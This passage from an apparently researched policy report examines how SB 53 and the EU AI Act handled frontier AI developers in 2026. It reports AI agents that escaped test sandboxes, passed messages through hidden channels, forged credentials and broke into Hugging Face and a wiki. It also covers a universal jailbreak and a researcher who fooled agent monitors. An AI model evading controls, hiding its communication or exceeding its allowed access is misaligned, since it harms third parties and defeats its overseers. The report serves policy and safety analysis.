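The framework's wording supports the critics. The condition mentions only a high or critical rating, not autonomy. The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a company can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. That argument would be of little use if low autonomy already exempted the company from the report.

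Two details of the table support OpenAI. The column is headed "Potential response", which is weaker than a commitment, and the rule appears in the row on long-range autonomy. OpenAI had also treated earlier GPT-5 models as having high capability in biology, so on the critics' reading it had owed such reports since 2025. It may have ignored its rule for months, or may never have understood it as the critics did.

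Even so, OpenAI had time to clarify the rule. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it predicted that its models would cross the high cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". A month later, its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) described "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities", though that model was still not consistent enough for the high rating. SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could probably have made the same release lawful by first rewriting one row of a table in its framework.

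Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because, as he described it, the law's minimum was for a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. Mowshowitz thought the possible fines were too small to make a company delay a release by even a day. He also noticed an awkward incentive, since OpenAI was exposed partly because it had made a good commitment and been honest about not meeting it.

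California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding or penalty had followed by early December 2026, so the meaning of the clause remains unsettled. The dispute resurfaced in July, when Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that another OpenAI model, used only inside the company, appeared to have reached the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. By then OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, so a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to bring under it.

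### METR's access to Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic gave an outside evaluator far more access than any compute-triggered law required. In August it had published a *Risk Report* (2026) that covered both released and unreleased models. One section examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's voluntary policy calls for stronger protections if the rate of progress doubles.

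METR reviewed that section using a private version of the report and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, were based at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about fifteen interviews. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models for its own testing.

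METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by that date.

In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" (Brinsa). Anthropic's public statement was literally true, but it would also have been true at 1.3, so readers could not have known that the company was within 2% of its threshold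 on that measure.

METR published a broader assessment the same day. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Their main benchmark analysis gave an estimate of 1.9 times, and estimates under other reasonable assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

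Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion.

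METR also disclosed limits to its independence. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

No compute-triggered law required Anthropic to open its records to METR. SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far third parties were involved. The EU Code often requires independent evaluators to test a model, but METR examined Anthropic's research records and its argument about risk, and did not test a model. The Illinois audits due from 2028 will come closer, but they will check whether a company followed its framework, whereas METR found that Anthropic's public account was less informative than its private one.

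Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports also began before SB 53 took effect. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025), dated 28 October, assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR had seen unredacted drafts. METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to change the public report after the first version of the review. The terms were less favourable for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The evaluators had only the internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

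Other developers have accepted similar checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. Meta took part even though it had declined to sign the EU Code. Separately, METR (2026) placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to attack the software that monitors the company's AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

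The laws may have encouraged companies to cooperate by making outside evaluation look inevitable. But no provision in them accounts for the depth of METR's access, and Anthropic could refuse such access next time without breaking SB 53.

### Reports that only regulators can read

The newest practice may be in documents the public never sees. A company that follows the EU Code gives the AI Office a model report when it puts a model on the European market. The report covers the company's evaluations, safeguards and reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. California's internal-use summaries are also new.

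There are good reasons for secrecy. A full account of how testers defeated a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans to its competitors. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law.

The drawback is that the public cannot tell whether the duties work. To write the California summary, a company might have set up a quarterly review of its internal models, with new tests and a named person in charge, or it might have pasted two paragraphs from an existing document into an email. Both companies would look the same to the public as one that missed the deadline.

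Public documents are a poor substitute for the copies regulators receive. Anthropic's two versions of the August report differed on the point METR thought mattered most, so a regulator's copy may not resemble the public one, and the regulator may well know more than METR could publish.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of models raises the same difficulty. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had begun this monitoring five months earlier, or about September 2025. The EU duties had begun the month before, and Newsom signed SB 53 that September. But OpenAI traced the work to a technical project, begun before GPT-5's release, to detect deception in models' written reasoning. The system card gives no sign that staff now assess the results on a legal timetable, though the California summaries might show whether they do.

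### Tests, documents and timing

The releases in the table give little sign that the laws changed which risks developers test for. In April 2025, OpenAI chose three categories of risk: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement. It tested for all three in both GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

The tests became harder, but no legal deadline appears to have prompted the change. OpenAI introduced its simulated-network test in April 2025, replaced its hacking challenges in July, and added network scenarios in August, November and February. It said it replaced the hacking challenges because some were trivial or failed to test meaningful skills. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI piloted a check that used anonymised real conversations to estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. The check came after SB 53 took effect, but OpenAI based it on its own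 research.

Outside testing also looks much the same before and after the dates. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5 for which OpenAI answered a checklist of questions, so that METR could judge whether the evaluation's results were misleading. METR (2025) also evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, as it did GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. CAISI and UK AISI had early access to some of OpenAI's 2025 models before they tested GPT-5.3-Codex.

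The outside testers' findings did not stop that release, and SB 53 sets no pass mark for such tests. UK AISI took about ten hours to write a universal jailbreak, a single message that gets past a model's safeguards on many requests. Given up to 200 tries, it worked on 77.8% of the forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. Other testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the safeguards and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI judged them "not blocking" because other layers of protection remained, and promised to fix them.

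The documents vary more between companies than between dates. On 5 February 2026, under the same California law, Anthropic published a 212-page system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI published a 33-page system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, by Mowshowitz's count. Anthropic added about 50 pages on sabotage. Some of the difference is reasonable because OpenAI's model was only for coding, but it also shows how much discretion the law gives companies.

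Internal use may be a newer subject of disclosure. OpenAI disclosed that its team had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve training and support deployment. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the tools that evaluated it, which Anthropic recognised as a risk if the model were misaligned. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 included an estimate that research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. SB 53's duties on internal use may have prompted some of these disclosures, but a simpler explanation is that the models had become useful enough to give developers something to disclose.

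The table comes closest to showing an effect in the timing of publication. OpenAI and Anthropic published their cards with their models both before and after the laws, so they had no delays to correct. Google's 22-day delay and xAI's 42-day delay both began before the EU duties applied, and the only later gap in the table is seven days, for Deep Think. This pattern is consistent with a law that made late publication riskier. But it rests on three releases, none of them from xAI after 2025, and public criticism had already given Google and xAI a reason to publish sooner.

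## What the 2026 incidents showed about reporting duties

Companies choose when to release a model and can prepare its system card in advance, but they can't plan for an accident this way. A duty to report incidents has an effect only if it leads a company to quickly tell a regulator something awkward that it might otherwise have kept to itself. Before the laws, no developer had promised to report incidents to a regulator by a deadline, so a company that filed a report because of a duty was doing something new. Several companies had occasion to file such a report after the incidents of summer 2026.

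### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, and meant many of them to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another in shared internal software. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled an outage of that software in early July did not know about the messages or grasp their significance, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after repairs.

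These tests measure how well a model can hack practice targets, so OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses for released products. Agents stuck on difficult tasks reached the internet and looked for the answers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. From 10 July they broke into its systems and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part.

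Hugging Face detected the attack and made it public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it, on both OpenAI's account and the attorney general's. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems and had told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI says that one of its own security alerts prompted an investigation on 19 July, that its staff made the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, and that it notified the company and published a statement on 21 July. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI claims it discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

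In late July, Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's sparse early statements with the much fuller account from Hugging Face, the victim. In those bullets, published on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. It published a full technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first statement. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day.

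Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that a recent Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Ortutay's *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), written for the Associated Press, also lists Google among the companies with recent incidents.

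### Why California required no report

California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. This follows from how the law defines a critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes three kinds of incident, and the statute includes a fourth, involving deception.

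| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | What fits the attack | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, that results in death or bodily injury | Agents gained unauthorised access to computer systems | Any known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
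| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents | Any known death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Agents evaded OpenAI's controls through hidden channels | Arguable |

The requirement of physical harm is the main limit on what must be reported. OpenAI's agents did almost exactly what the item on loss of control describes, except that they injured nobody. The item on catastrophic risk also covers financial damage, but its threshold is $1 billion, so an intrusion that cost Hugging Face $100 million would have reached a tenth of it.

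The deception item is harder to dismiss because it requires neither injury nor damage. The agents passed messages through channels OpenAI had not approved and forged credentials for its internal software. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether models would deceive their developer, so the exception for tests may not apply. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot", which makes it difficult to argue that the episode showed no increase in risk. But getting past a technical barrier is not obviously the same as deceiving someone, and the agents often wrote openly about their actions in reasoning that OpenAI could read. The state's conclusion implies that it did not think this item applied either, but a stricter regulator could reasonably have disagreed.

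In California, the main model's unreleased status mattered less than the absence of injuries. SB 53's list of incidents covers frontier models whether or not a company has released them. The model would still have had to pass 10^26 operations to count, and it very likely did, since OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Release does matter for the law's public reports, which are due only when a company deploys a model. Outsiders therefore had no system card from which to learn that the model existed or what it could do.

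If SB 53 had covered a loss of control without injury, its deadline would have added little speed in July. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so it would have had 15 days, until 4 August, to report. It published its first statement two weeks before that. (The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because it requires an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.)

The reporting deadline could have mattered more in the spring. If the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May had counted as an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to California by mid-June, more than three weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. The report would not have stopped the agents, but someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what had happened and what it meant. OpenAI's own account suggests that the people in charge in July did not have that information.

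From January 2027 New York will set a shorter deadline, requiring reports within 72 hours, but its list of incidents has the same gaps. The California Legislature required the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as developers, but this helps little. Hugging Face could have used that channel, but at first it did not know that a frontier developer was involved, and the same definition applies to its report.

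### Why European law reached further

The AI Act's definition, reproduced in DLA Piper (2025), counts an event involving an AI system as serious if it leads directly or indirectly to harms including death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so in Europe it also has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even one that hurts nobody.

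In Europe, whether an incident must be reported depends heavily on the model's stage of development. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade group for smaller technology companies, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe, and that its provider had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also conclude in their legal analysis, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the attack was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be.

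The case for a duty looks stronger here because, by OpenAI's account, a model already on the market did part of the damage when agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. But this is a weak basis for a reporting system, because the same break-in might have created no duty to tell anyone in Brussels if OpenAI had been testing only its research model that week.

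OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, as Herbosch notes, but it is less clear how soon. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. However, a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of incidents before they became public. The official's statement comes from *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a repost of uncertain origin, so it deserves some caution.

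Both statements could be true. The AI Office may have received a confidential notice without telling members of Parliament, so that the Commission learned from the notice and Benifei from the blog post. If the official was right, OpenAI told the Commission within about a day of connecting its agents to the attack, well within the Code's five-day limit. The notice would also have been given before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine OpenAI.

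### The wiki in Graz

In May, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for software developers in Graz, Austria, and used it to pass messages to one another. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the agents added roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and published their account on 4 September. The next day, OpenAI confirmed the episode, acknowledged that it had not disclosed it publicly, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour.

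On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report on the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which credits Reuters. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it arrived. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives the same sequence and also found no filing date. The public record therefore shows only that OpenAI filed by 7 September, about four months after the agents' activity began.

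Sources disagree on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. The disagreement may come from an ambiguous answer by Regnier. As reported in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), he said that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but did not specify which incident it covered. He was answering questions about the wiki, so Reuters may have thought he meant a report on the wiki when he meant the one on Hugging Face. Until the Commission clarifies this, the reported wiki filing is weak evidence that the duty worked.

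The date matters because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, Article 55 requires providers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" the relevant information about serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Act gives no number of days, but the Code sets deadlines. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known of the episode weeks before they confirmed it. If they learned of it on 15 August, for example, a five-day deadline would have expired on 20 August and a fifteen-day deadline on 30 August, so a filing in the first week of September would have missed both.

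But neither deadline clearly applied. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so The Next Web concludes that such an episode has "no obvious reporting clock". Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said whether the agents ran on a released model. If they ran only on research models, the exemption for testing could apply here too.

A third case had a clearer outcome. On 11 September, independent researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may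 be reading "serious incident" narrowly. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that was unsure could still have filed one.

### What prompted each disclosure

| Incident | How the public learned of it | Report to a regulator | Most likely source of the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | AI Office received one; California did not require one | The victim, then the company's choice; the EU report probably came from the duty |
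| Anthropic model's access to three organisations | Anthropic | AI Office reportedly told before publication | The company's choice, perhaps with some influence from the EU duty |
| Meta breakout | Meta | None publicly confirmed | The company's choice |
| DseWiki | Outside researchers | Disputed; filing date withheld | The researchers |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | None by 18 September | The researchers |

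The report on Hugging Face is the best evidence that a duty produced something new. OpenAI faced the same event under two laws and filed a report where the law gave it reason to. Its governance framework, published less than two months before the attack, also promised a legal check on whether each incident was reportable. But Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the press before OpenAI made the connection, so OpenAI had little to lose by informing a regulator and might well have done so without any law.

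The wiki and RubyGems incidents were harder tests of reporting duties because no victim had already disclosed what happened. In both, outside researchers informed the public months later, and there is no confirmed, dated report to a regulator. Some of this nondisclosure may have been lawful. But a reporting duty depends on the company noticing an incident and then deciding that it is serious, and in each case OpenAI failed to do at least one of these promptly.

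Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures are harder to judge. They came soon after OpenAI's, when journalists and officials were asking whether other laboratories had the same problem, and that pressure is enough to explain both. Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office later judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes continuing doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

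Public cases are also a skewed sample. If a company finds a problem, reports it confidentially and fixes it, outsiders may never hear of it, so the duties may have worked better than these five incidents suggest. Official counts would help, but neither California nor the Commission had published any by early December 2026. California's incident reports are confidential, as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains, and the first yearly summary is not due until January 2027.

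Judging by the available numbers, most losses of control apparently never reached a regulator as incident reports. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is publicly known to have filed one incident report with the AI Office, or two if Reuters was right about the wiki. The figure of 80 comes from one side in a lawsuit and may include many trivial cases. But the company disclosed it to the attorney general's office during an investigation, not under SB 53's reporting duty.

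### Proposals to widen the duty

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, a law the company had not supported until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

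OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, covering conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This change would have brought in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had already admitted to, because the definition did not require anyone to be hurt. It would probably also have brought in the Anthropic model's access to three organisations. It probably would not have covered the wiki takeover, which outsiders revealed soon afterwards, because the agents wrote on an open site and took nothing confidential.

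Critics questioned OpenAI's motives more than its proposal. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that small companies could not absorb the compliance costs that large ones could. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February, welcomed the specific request. He said the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers.

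Neither Newsom's office nor Senator Wiener's spokesperson replied to Politico's questions about the request, according to The Next Web. But Wiener told Mission Local in September that Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047, which he believes would have covered the attack. He has a good case on reporting. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested or because technical controls failed critically. The bill did not require that anyone be injured first. OpenAI could have argued that an attack aimed at test answers did not raise the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, but that would have been awkward for a company publicly calling the attack a warning.

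Newsom has since moved towards Wiener's position. On 18 November his administration recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development and state authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The bill he had vetoed also provided for shutdowns and outside audits. The announcement cited "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Ziosi and her co-authors had also urged California eight days earlier, in *Trust but Verify*, to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. These were only recommendations, so SB 53's narrower definition remained in force.

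A federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, could repeat the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. Its reportable events include loss of control and models hiding their actions from monitoring, even if no one is injured. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill requires a report only if these events happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents began their attack during a structured test, so the company could have argued that the bill did not apply.

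## What regulators enforced, and when

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 July 2026, California could already seek penalties under SB 53, but the European Commission could not impose fines under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules until 2 August. By early December, neither was publicly known to have penalised a frontier developer under these laws. The Commission had sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and California had sued OpenAI under older laws that have no compute threshold.

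| Date | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin, without fines | AI Act |
| 1 January 2026 | California's duties and penalties begin | SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains powers to investigate and fine | AI Act |
| 24 August 2026 | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | AI Act |
| End of September 2026 | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI | State investigation |
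| October 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents | AI Act |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Unfair-competition and public-nuisance law |
| 1 January 2027 | The first duties and penalties begin in New York and Illinois | RAISE Act; Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act |

### Europe's year without fines

Providers of systemic-risk models had to follow the AI Act from August 2025. But until August 2026, the Commission could not investigate them, order them to correct a problem or fine them (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

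To fill this gap, the Commission planned for the AI Office to act on "qualified alerts" about risky models from a panel of independent experts, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*. But at the end of July 2026, the Commission said in a press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, that the panel had "recently held its first meeting". The panel can therefore have sent few alerts, if any, during the year it was supposed to cover.

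Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach that year as "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies could largely choose how much to cooperate. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP, while Anthropic was under continued pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic also declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

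Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that once the enforcement powers began, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access before then. The prospect of these powers may therefore have helped the Commission in negotiations, though OpenAI's offer suggests that some companies saw advantages in cooperating anyway.

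### What the Commission can do now

The European Commission can now demand documents, examine models, order providers to correct problems, and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes these powers, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) details the procedure.

The Commission may ask for source code, model weights and all the access to the model that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn which tests they ran. METR's review of Anthropic involved no such access.

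Fining a company takes longer. The Commission opens proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The company can also ask to see the evidence. The Commission can ask questions or evaluate a model without first opening proceedings. In an urgent case, it can also keep a model off the market before proceedings begin, if there is a serious risk and the evidence initially points to a breach.

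A small staff limits how often the Commission can use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to examine Anthropic. At that rate, 36 people could examine about 14 companies at once if they did nothing else. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

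### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent letters headed "Simple request for information". More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The letters asked about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported. Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their additional duties under Article 55.

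Mätzler reads the letters as a check on whether companies had used the year without fines to prepare. The AI Office expected them to know whether their models posed systemic risk, to have drafted their documentation, and to have signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. A company that had done nothing until August would have had to prepare a year's worth of documents at short notice.

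The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the round left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among those left out. Both had already told the Commission about their incidents, and an official said in a report carried by Euronext that the Commission had yet to decide whether to "follow up more formally".

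The Commission followed up, first with a public warning. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. On 9 October the Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on losses of control and on how well people can monitor new models.

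OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests by mid-October, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). In speeches that month, Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

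In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers would be some of the best available evidence on whether practice changed, but they are confidential.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it was preparing to do so against both companies in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

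A case about the summer's break-ins would face two legal obstacles. The AI Act exempts research, and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The break-ins also happened before the Commission gained the power to issue fines on 2 August 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that it may not fine them for earlier conduct.

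Article 101 of the AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company that ignores a request for information or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Such a case would be easier to bring, because the breach would have happened after August 2026 and the Commission would not have to prove that the underlying test was unsafe.

Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders in an open letter to use the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. A request for information produces another declaration, so it does little to reduce this dependence unless the AI Office also examines a model.

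### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta could seek penalties under SB 53 from the day it took effect, but he began investigating OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack.

California attorney general Rob Bonta's investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack was public by early September. At the time, Bonta said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico article. He also had separate leverage over OpenAI through a binding agreement the company signed when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model.

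California Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A coalition of 15 states also pressed OpenAI about the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None of these steps depended on how much computation OpenAI had used to train its models.

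Bonta sued on 16 November. The complaint by the California Attorney General makes three main accusations:

- OpenAI misled the public. It promised secure test environments and constant monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak.
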